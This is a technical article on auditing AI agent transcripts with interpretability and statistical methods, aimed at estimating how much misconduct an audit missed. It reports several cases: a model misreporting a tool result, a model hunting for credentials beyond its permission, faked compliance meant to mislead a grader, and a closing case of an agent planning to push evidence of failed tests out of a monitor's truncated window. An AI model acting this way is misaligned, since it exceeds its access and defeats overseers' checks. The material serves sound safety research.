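Both models start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. The researchers insert an activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error:

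$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The verbalizer and reconstructor first train on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. After this training, the versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

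This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text. To check for a code in the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

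The summaries may have introduced their own bias, because the prompt asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The researchers did not carefully study how this affected the later descriptions.

### Checking a description by other means

Some of the best evidence for verbalizers comes from cases where a description suggested an explanation that researchers could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they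 later found such data.

The verbalizer also helped in the case where Opus 4.6 reported 491 although a tool had returned 492. References to deception appeared in its description of the wrong number but not in its descriptions of the tokens before it, which suggested that the model hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output, supported the view that the model had relied on its own earlier answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

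An auditor can also test a description by editing it. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description mentioned a rabbit, which is how the model usually ended the second line. They changed the rabbit, the carrots and a rhyming word in the description to a mouse, cheese and "house". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's own activation $h$:

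$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". But it succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd. Another objection is that adding the idea of a mouse makes any model more likely to write "mouse".

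A second experiment avoids that problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

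### Invented details and repeated claims

Verbalizers often invent details. In a test on ordinary text, a verbalizer describing a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

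The reconstructor can help somewhat to separate true claims from false ones. On average, removing a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims reliably.

Agreement across tokens is a more practical check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. This is what one would expect if the model keeps a real concept active for a while but the verbalizer invents details separately each time. If a claim appears in a fraction $r$ of descriptions when it is true and $f$ when it is false, and the descriptions are independent, then seeing it in all of $k$ descriptions gives

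$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{r}{f}\right)^k$$

Suppose the old odds are 1 to 4, $r$ is 80% and $f$ is 20%. One appearance raises the odds to 1 to 1, and three raise them to 16 to 1. In practice the gain is smaller, because neighbouring tokens share a context and the verbalizer can repeat a plausible mistake. If it always repeats the mistake, three appearances are no stronger evidence than one. Choosing some tokens farther apart helps, although a state that lasts for only a few tokens may then appear only once.

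The test also covered only claims about the text, because the researchers had no way to score claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic regards consistent mentions of a concept across tokens as solid evidence that the model represents it, but the concept may still have had no effect on what the model did.

### How well verbalizers work in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions could reveal that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't write this down. They described 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcripts with at least one description that referred to an evaluation. These made up more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote about being tested. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work also had such a description, and both were conversations about designing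 evaluations.

The rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away. Making test prompts more realistic never raised the rate. These results support comparisons between groups of transcripts, but they don't show how strongly the model suspected a test in any single transcript.

The method also missed clear cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model itself wrote about being tested. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. An auditor therefore can't clear a segment just because its descriptions look harmless.

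In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out what was wrong with a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The model had learned from synthetic documents about a made-up research paper on biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. It had also learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it did so. One of its habits was to add chocolate to recipes.

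Agents with a verbalizer could identify the root cause without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. SAEs didn't reliably help because they revealed separate habits but not the idea that connected them. The verbalizer did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It also didn't help agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the synthetic documents, because they found these documents almost at once.

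Two details make the result less general. The researchers had extended the grading rules to count evidence from inside the model as well as from training data. The result also depended on the layer, since a verbalizer for a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about the link to reward models.

Verbalizers are too slow for whole agent runs. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of the flagged turn in the invented run would take 500,000 tokens, and describing the whole run would take 100 million. The researchers consider verbalizers impractical for even a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. It makes sense to describe perhaps 20 tokens before, during and after the suspicious act, and the same number in a similar harmless turn.

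### Asking questions about activations

An auditor who already has a hypothesis may prefer to ask about it directly. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a system for this at the research lab Transluce. Its encoder turns each activation $a$ of the model under study into a short list of concepts:

$$a' = W_{emb}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 concept values and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{emb}$ turns the result back into a vector. A language model, the decoder, receives these vectors and a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The encoder never receives the question, so it has to produce concepts useful for many questions.

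The researchers trained both parts on web text. The decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts in the previous 16, which encouraged it to learn what activations imply about later text. The decoder then learned to answer questions about what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model under study, had assumed about its users.

In one test, a user asked Llama for a large prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint much more often, especially when the researchers removed the limit on concepts and gave it the full activations. But those activations came from the user's message, which contained the hint, so the decoder's answers could show only that Llama had read the hint, not that it had used it. Llama's inability to answer these questions without the hint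 is better evidence that it used the hint.

The decoder also did well on some jailbreaks. When a harmful request was disguised as a dream, it correctly identified what Llama was about to do in half of the cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each method and jailbreak. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't choose the wording this way and should expect lower accuracy.

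The concept list lets an auditor check the decoder's answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually mentioned the user's safety, but in about half of the cases the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. A concept whose label included legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. That label also included full stops, so the auditor would want to know how often the concept is active on harmless requests before treating this as confirmation of the decoder's answer.

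The decoder's account of an arithmetic error is better supported. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what else the model was considering. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier research had corrected this error by suppressing date-related neurons, which shows that those neurons affected the answer.

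A verbalizer is better for forming a hypothesis because its prompt doesn't suggest one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering models and found that rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. These models also gave confident but invented answers. A decoder is more convenient for asking the same question at many tokens, but the auditor also needs to ask it about harmless turns. Huang and colleagues trained with 16-token passages, which are far shorter than an agent's turn, so the decoder would need testing on agent runs first.

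### Tracing causes from turn to turn

The misconduct in a flagged turn may have causes much earlier in the run. An attribution graph shows possible causes as a network. Each node is an active feature or an output, and each edge estimates how much one node affects another. An ordinary graph has separate nodes for every token. Der and colleagues built smaller graphs from the turn-averaged features described earlier. In their example of ten turns and 250 tokens, with 128 features at each of four layers, this cuts the number of possible nodes from 128,000 to about 5,000.

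The weight of an edge from feature $A$ to feature $B$ is

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t\in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A\cdot g_t)$$

$T_A$ is the turn in which $A$ is active and $|T_A|$ is its length in tokens. $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the strength of $A$ at token $t$, which is the same throughout the turn for a turn-averaged feature, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the feature's direction. The remaining term, $g_t$, is the gradient. It measures how the average value of $B$ over its own turn $T_B$ would respond to a small change in the activation at token $t$:

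$$g_t = \frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{s\in T_B}\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_t}\right)^{T}\hat{d}_B$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in $A$'s layer, and $h_s$ is the activation at token $s$ in $B$'s layer. The edge weight is the strength of $A$ times the effect that a small push in $A$'s direction would have on $B$, averaged over the tokens of both turns.

Suppose $A$ has a strength of 3 in a turn of four tokens, and a one-unit push at each token would change $B$ by 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 respectively. The weight is $3 \times 0.4 / 4 = 0.3$.

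Der and colleagues used this method on a 14-turn chat in which the chatbot first refused a request, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. They used software to remove the less influential parts, which left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and then picked out a readable chain by hand. It led from features for AI safety disclaimers, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns, through a feature for jailbreak prompts, to one for repetitive text. With per-token features, the chain led to features for chemical compounds and JSON, a data format, and did not explain the output.

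This is one chat, and a person chose which edges to follow. Qwen only read the chat, so the graph can't establish why the original chatbot failed.

In a more systematic test, the researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of separate instructions and asked eight questions that each concerned one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral question, but by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below the average of 8.3% per paragraph. An auditor would have learned little without the neutral question for comparison.

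Edge weights are estimates based on very small changes, so Der and colleagues checked them by pushing the activations in a source feature's direction throughout its turn and measuring the change in the target feature. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, using 300 chats of two, four or six turns. The predicted direction of the effect was almost always right. The predicted sizes matched the measured ones less well for turn-averaged features than for per-token features, and the match was worse in longer chats. Some mismatch is inevitable because the weight includes the source feature's strength and an average over its turn, while each test pushed every token by the same amount. The test measured only changes in features, so it doesn't show whether the edges predict changes in what the model writes.

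In the invented run of 200 turns, a turn-level graph with four layers would still have up to 102,400 nodes. The auditor could limit it to the flagged turn and the turns that seem relevant, but the graph would omit any causes in the other turns.

### Resampling and steering: the Mythos Preview investigations

Anthropic investigated overly aggressive actions by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, drawing on training runs and on its own staff's use of the model. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, which is a code change with a digital signature. The environment lacked the necessary credentials, so the model went looking for Git credentials in the computer's memory. (Git is the software that records changes to code.)

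The text shows that the model went beyond what a user would expect, but not necessarily whether the model regarded this as breaking a rule or as ordinary troubleshooting. Across the destructive and overeager actions that Anthropic studied, active features often indicated some awareness that the action was unsafe or against the rules. Descriptions from a verbalizer also indicated this awareness. The two methods can make different mistakes, so their agreement is useful, but neither shows whether the awareness affected the action.

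Resampling can show how likely the model was to take an action. The auditor restores the run to the point just before the action and lets the model continue many times. Anthropic used resampled transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, in one of its tests of how destructive Mythos Preview was.

Suppose that in the invented run, 40 of 100 continuations from just before the edit also rewrite the test. That would mean the action was not a one-off accident. If only 5 of 100 continuations from ten turns earlier do so, something in those ten turns made the rewrite more likely, and the auditor can resample from points in between to find where the rate rises.

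The auditor can then combine resampling with steering. If 20 of 100 continuations rewrite the test when the auditor suppresses the flagged feature, the rate has fallen from $p_1 = 0.4$ to $p_2 = 0.2$. With $n$ samples in each group, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 0.063$$

The difference is 3.2 times this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should also steer with a random direction of the same strength, because any large change to the activations may disrupt the agent.

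In Anthropic's steering experiments, features for transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. Where the actions became less likely, the feature made the problem more prominent, and the model became cautious or refused. A feature for unsafe and risky code may therefore work partly as a warning, in which case amplifying it would produce more refusals and suppressing it would make dangerous behaviour more likely.

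A firing feature doesn't establish intent. The same feature can be active in an agent about to break a rule and in one about to stop because it has recognised the rule. An agent that recognises a risk and continues has shown evidence of awareness, but it may have thought the risk acceptable or believed that it had permission. A feature's effect also changes with context, so a steering result from other prompts may not apply to the flagged segment, and the auditor has to repeat the test there.

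Evidence for deliberate concealment can be stronger when a description includes a purpose. In one training episode, Mythos Preview broke an instruction about how to do a task and added a false sign that it had complied. The verbalizer's descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. The auditor could see from the output alone that it was misleading, but the descriptions added a possible motive, which the auditor could test by resampling with and without signs of a grader.

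The cause may also lie in training rather than in the run. Anthropic had some success tracing aggressive behaviour to training data that rewarded it. It struggled to explain the changes during later training in terms of more general mechanisms inside the model, and many of the behaviours were already present before that training.

### Why causal methods work less well in agent runs

Many causal methods need two inputs that differ in only one respect. In activation patching, for example, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copy activations from one run into the other to find which ones change the answer from Paris to Rome. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* examined the use of such methods on the web agents described earlier. In 32.6% of their 2,071 choices on live websites, these agents chose page elements that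 didn't exist.

Good and bad actions usually came from different pages, tasks and histories, so there was no fixed baseline for comparison. The researchers tried to make pairs by removing the element an agent had correctly chosen and rerunning the step, but the agent then invented an element only 38% of the time. The two versions of the run also diverged by the next step, where the agent chose the same element in only 28% of cases and was often on a quite different page.

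The agent also relied on different information at different steps. When the list of available elements was its only source, scrambling the list often changed its choice. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its record of earlier actions. An auditor who tested only one input might therefore wrongly conclude that the input was irrelevant.

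No single small part of the model caused most of the errors either. The best adjustment to selected components corrected 8.9% of the invented choices and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. The SAE, which was trained on ordinary text, did not help.

Probes and steering worked much better. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted an invented choice with an AUC of 0.80, before the agent had written anything. Steering with the direction from a later probe corrected 85% of invented choices and spoiled 7% of valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 choices, steering would correct about 574 and spoil about 98. But when the researchers changed the list of elements from JSON to a numbered list, the probe and the steering became much less effective, so the direction seems to have depended partly on the format of the prompt.

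These problems are less serious when the auditor tests a single step, because the history stays fixed and only the activations change. The auditor can compare the next action across many samples and stop before the runs diverge. Repeating the test with the same content in another format is also worthwhile. For a plan that develops over dozens of turns, a single-step test shows only whether the chosen direction affects that step. To test the whole plan, the auditor has to run the agent to completion in a restored copy of the environment and compare how often the runs end in misconduct, because individual runs no longer match turn by turn.

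## Estimating what the audit missed

The staged audit of the invented collection ends with about seven confirmed bad runs. Those could be most of the bad runs if the collection contains 10, or about 1% of them if it contains 700, so the auditor can't estimate recall from the finds alone, however alarming they are. The auditor also needs evidence about bad runs that the audit could have missed. Ways to get it include reading some of the unflagged runs, planting misconduct and counting how much of it the audit finds, and comparing methods that are likely to make different mistakes.

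### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The scan flagged 108 of the 10,000 runs, which leaves 9,892. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of these at random, reads them and finds nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of the unflagged runs is bad, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen runs are all good is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

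Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, or about 99 of the 9,892 unflagged runs. Only two of the unflagged runs are actually bad, but the auditor can't know that. The sample can't rule out a recall as low as 7% for the audit.

The sample had only a 6% chance of including either of the two bad runs. It contained 60 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the 108 flagged runs. To lower the upper bound to 10 missed runs, the auditor would have to read almost 3,000 runs and find no bad ones. If the sample of 300 had contained one bad run, the best estimate would have been 33 missed runs, with an upper bound of about 156. Random sampling is much better at ruling out a large number of missed runs than at counting a few. If 5% of the unflagged runs were bad, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them.

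The second-stage reader also rejected about 91 of the flagged runs. These rejected runs include 0.8 bad runs on average, and they are few enough that the auditor can have another model reread them all.

All of this assumes that whoever reads the sample recognises misconduct. If the reader detects only a fraction $r$ of bad runs, the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{r\,n}$$

The 300 clean runs are compatible with 110 missed runs if $r$ is 90%, and with 198 if $r$ is 50%. The staged audit's reader may fall short of its 90% detection rate on runs the scan missed, since some of them probably contain less for any method to notice. If the reader can't detect some kind of misconduct at all, no sample size gives a bound on how many missed runs contain it.

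While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers then looked at summaries and related transcripts, and saw no clear deceptive or highly surprising actions except ones that were at least roughly aimed at solving the task. If the sample had been 300,000 random transcripts and the review had caught every such action, those not aimed at the task would occur in at most about 1 in 100,000 transcripts. If the review had caught only a tenth of them, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't report the review's recall, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

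Comparing an automatic grader with human judgement helps estimate what an audit missed only if the comparison measures recall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation. Two of them graded 186 activation descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97%, which leaves about six disagreements. Suppose the grader missed a reference to testing in all six. Its recall would then be 94% if 100 of the descriptions contained such a reference, but 50% if only 12 did.

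The auditor can get more from 300 readings by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed runs should be more common if the probe works at all. Suppose both missed runs are among the 500 unflagged runs with the highest scores. If the auditor reads 200 of those 500 and 100 of the other 9,392, the chance of finding at least one bad run rises from 6% to 64%. To avoid overstating the total, the auditor gives each bad run a weight based on its chance $\pi_j$ of being in the sample:

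$$\text{estimated missed runs} = \sum_{j\ \text{found}} \frac{1}{\pi_j}$$

A bad run sampled from the top 500 then counts as 2.5 runs in the estimate, and one from the rest counts as 94. In a uniform sample, every bad run would count as 33. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 8 runs to 1.7, but the bound on the low-scoring runs is weaker. Even if all 100 sampled from that group are clean, there could still be about 282 bad runs among the 9,392. This matters if the scan missed a bad run because no candidate feature matched the conduct, since such a run could have any score.

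### Planting known episodes

With so few real cases, an auditor can learn more from misconduct whose location is known. Suppose the auditor adds 50 bad runs to the collection before the scan, without telling the people who will review the flags. If the scan flags 40 of them, its recall on such episodes is 80%. For an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ episodes, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

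$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

which here runs from about 67% to 89%.

The planted runs should go through the later stages too. If the reader keeps 36 of the 40, the two stages together have a recall of 72%, with an interval of 58% to 83%. Dividing the seven confirmed runs by these rates gives a total of about 10 bad runs, with a range of 8 to 12, which suggests that the audit missed between one and five. This range is far narrower than the one from the random sample. But the estimate holds only if real misconduct is as easy to detect as the planted kind, and with so few cases the number missed also varies by chance.

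Average recall can hide large differences between kinds of misconduct. Suppose the scan caught 24 of 25 blatant planted episodes and 16 of 25 subtle ones. If nine in ten real cases are subtle, the scan's recall on real cases is about 67%, not 80%. An auditor should therefore report recall for each kind separately. The auditor should also include at least one kind that wasn't used to choose the candidate features, because otherwise the test measures only how well the audit finds what its designers had in mind.

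How an auditor produces the episodes also affects how detectable they are. The simplest method is to write a bad turn into an ordinary run and replay it, but the model never chose that misconduct, so features connected with the choice may be missing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Opus 4.8 by inserting reasoning and actions that began an attempt to compromise AI safety research, then letting the model continue. According to the institute's summary, which Anthropic published, Opus 4.8 actively continued the attempt 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 7%. When a model continues the attempt, it writes the misconduct itself, but at a rate of 1% an auditor would need about 5,000 tries to collect 50 such episodes.

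Auditors can also stage a situation that tempts the agent and keep the runs in which it misbehaves, but the agent may recognise the test. Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time when UK AISI asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks.

Anthropic also found a difference inside the model when it applied probes for evaluation awareness to real coding sessions by its staff and to simulated sessions derived from real ones. Only about 30% of the simulated sessions scored at or below the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the two kinds were alike. An audit that uses evaluation awareness as a candidate feature could therefore catch planted episodes because they resemble tests, and miss real ones that don't.

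### Auditing exercises

Researchers also use planted behaviour to test auditors more broadly. In an auditing exercise, they train a model to have a hidden flaw and count how often people or agents discover it. In a blind exercise from 2025, four teams investigated a model that secretly exploited errors in reward models, similar to the model Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used. Three teams succeeded. The successful teams used SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data, among other methods, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate is also wide, at about 19% to 99%.

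Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives success rates for the later exercise, in which the auditor was an AI agent. Without access to the training data, agents with an activation verbalizer identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The best-equipped agents therefore still missed the hidden motivation in about six out of seven attempts.

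At these rates, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such flaw. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, and each attempt has a 13% chance of finding it if it does. After one attempt that finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is still about 47%. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 95% chance of finding an existing flaw, but attempts with the same agent and tools will often fail for the same reason.

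*AuditBench* (2026) also shows that interpretability tools aren't always the most useful. It tests investigator agents on 56 models, which cover 14 hidden behaviours, two methods of instilling them and two levels of adversarial training. The agents did best with black-box tools, which help them prompt the model and study its answers without access to its activations.

The results may also depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that narrow finetuning can make results vary a lot with the details of training, and that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example from earlier research, in which auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the documents that had taught the model about its hidden objective, but not with one trained without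 them. An auditor looking for unknown misconduct has no such documents.

These exercises also differ from an audit of stored runs. The investigator in an exercise can question the model any number of times and has to find one lasting trait, while an auditor has to find particular acts in a fixed record. A 13% success rate in an exercise is therefore not an estimate of the share of bad runs that an audit would catch.

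### Comparing methods with different blind spots

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. An auditor can do the same with two methods of finding misconduct. Suppose one method finds $n_1$ bad runs, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ runs are on both lists. If the methods are independent, the share of the second list that the first method also found, $m/n_2$, estimates the first method's recall. The estimated total is then

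$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose that, after people check every flag, the probe has found 8 bad runs in the invented collection and a text classifier has found 5. If the two methods were independent, they would have about 4 runs in common, and the estimated total would be 8 × 5 / 4 = 10, which is correct. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the overlap.

| Runs on both lists | Different bad runs found | Estimated total | True total |
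|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

With lists this short, a difference of one run changes the estimate considerably. In the last row, the probe found everything the classifier found, so the estimated number of missed bad runs is zero, although two were missed.

The same error occurs in large collections when some misconduct is harder for every method to find. Suppose there are 100 bad runs, 50 blatant and 50 subtle. Each of two methods catches 90% of the blatant runs and 10% of the subtle ones, and within each group their mistakes are independent. Each method finds 50 runs, and 41 runs are on both lists. The estimated total is $50 \times 50 / 41$, or about 61. Together the methods have found 59 different runs, so the auditor would conclude that only about two are missing, when 41 are. Because the same cases are easy for most methods to detect,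 it is safer to treat a capture-recapture estimate as a minimum.

Methods that use different evidence are less likely to share a blind spot. Two language models that read the same transcript will both miss reasoning the agent didn't write down, and two probes at the same layer will both miss a signal that is present only at another layer. A text reader and a probe on the agent's activations are a better pair. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 differed by method. When it reviewed training transcripts, it found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes the model speculated in writing about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. When it used an activation verbalizer instead, it found signs in 0.5% of episodes that the model was adapting its behaviour to game a grader. The recall of the text review can't be calculated from these figures, because the samples and definitions differed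 and many of the cases in the 0.5% may be harmless. A capture-recapture estimate would require running both methods on the same episodes, checking the flags and counting the overlap.

### Evaluators from one model family

The evaluation of Opus 4.8 has drawn criticism for relying largely on models from its own family. Opus 4.7 summarised and rated the training transcripts. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals acted as the two investigators in about 2,600 simulated audits, and both scored the results. Opus 4.7 alone scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants. Models with similar training may regard the same conduct as normal, so their agreement does not show that they are right. Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, but one would expect that whether they were both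 right or both made the same mistakes.

Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but doesn't consider this a large factor. It cites a separate test of whether Claude models favour work labelled as Claude's. That test doesn't measure shared blind spots, since a judge that ignores the label can still overlook the same problem as the model it is judging.

A better reply comes from an external comparison by UK AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic originally released. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were the investigators, and both also served as judges, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the judges' average scores, Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of six measures. This makes it less likely that its good results came only from lenient Claude judges.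 But the comparison covered 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit, with simulated users and tools. It also didn't repeat the review of training transcripts, where people might never have seen a problem that Opus 4.7 overlooked. All three judges worked from text, so they could all miss anything the model didn't write.

Evaluators from the same family can still be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it to criticise a draft of the alignment assessment. It wrote that the draft was broadly accurate but that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model behaved differently to do well in training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable. An auditor could test for shared blind spots more directly by taking a random sample of runs that the first reader cleared, giving them to a reader from another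 developer, and counting the new finds.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an audit's conclusions only if the report gives the size of the search as well as its results. The table lists the main items for the invented audit and for Anthropic's monitoring of SAE features during Opus 4.8's post-training.

| Item | Invented audit | Feature monitoring of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
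| Runs and tokens scanned | All 10,000 runs, 2 billion tokens | Periodic samples of transcripts, number not given |
| Layers | One | Not given |
| Concepts | One, with its own probe | Reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness, distress and possibly others |
| Threshold | Flags 1% of good runs | 99th percentile of a calibration set whose size and contents Anthropic does not describe |
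| Flags reviewed | A model read all 108 flagged runs, and 17 went to close study | Claude clustered and filtered the flags, and people reviewed the most concerning ones, with no counts |
| Estimated recall | 72% on planted episodes (58% to 83%), and up to about 99 missed runs according to the random sample | Not given |
| Never examined | Text of 9,592 unflagged runs, all other layers, any concept without a probe | Transcripts outside the samples, with no count or list of other gaps |

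Anthropic describes the method clearly enough for others to imitate, but gives no error rates for it or for the similar pipeline for Mythos Preview. The published examples show that the features can find answer-switching and reward hacking, but not how common either was. Other kinds of misconduct may have occurred even though Anthropic didn't mention them.

Anthropic gives more detail about its search for unwritten reasoning about graders than about its feature monitoring. For the search, it reports the rough position of the layer and the number of tokens it sampled from each episode, so readers can judge what the search could have missed. Similar information about the feature monitoring would have taken only a few more sentences.

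The list of unexamined material should include text that a reader never received, even if the report counts the run as read. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, a language model checked whether Opus 4.8 had finished its work, but received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script that controlled the check and decided that the checker was wrong to reject its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes. An audit with the same cut-off would count this run as read, although the reader might never have received the evidence of failed tests.
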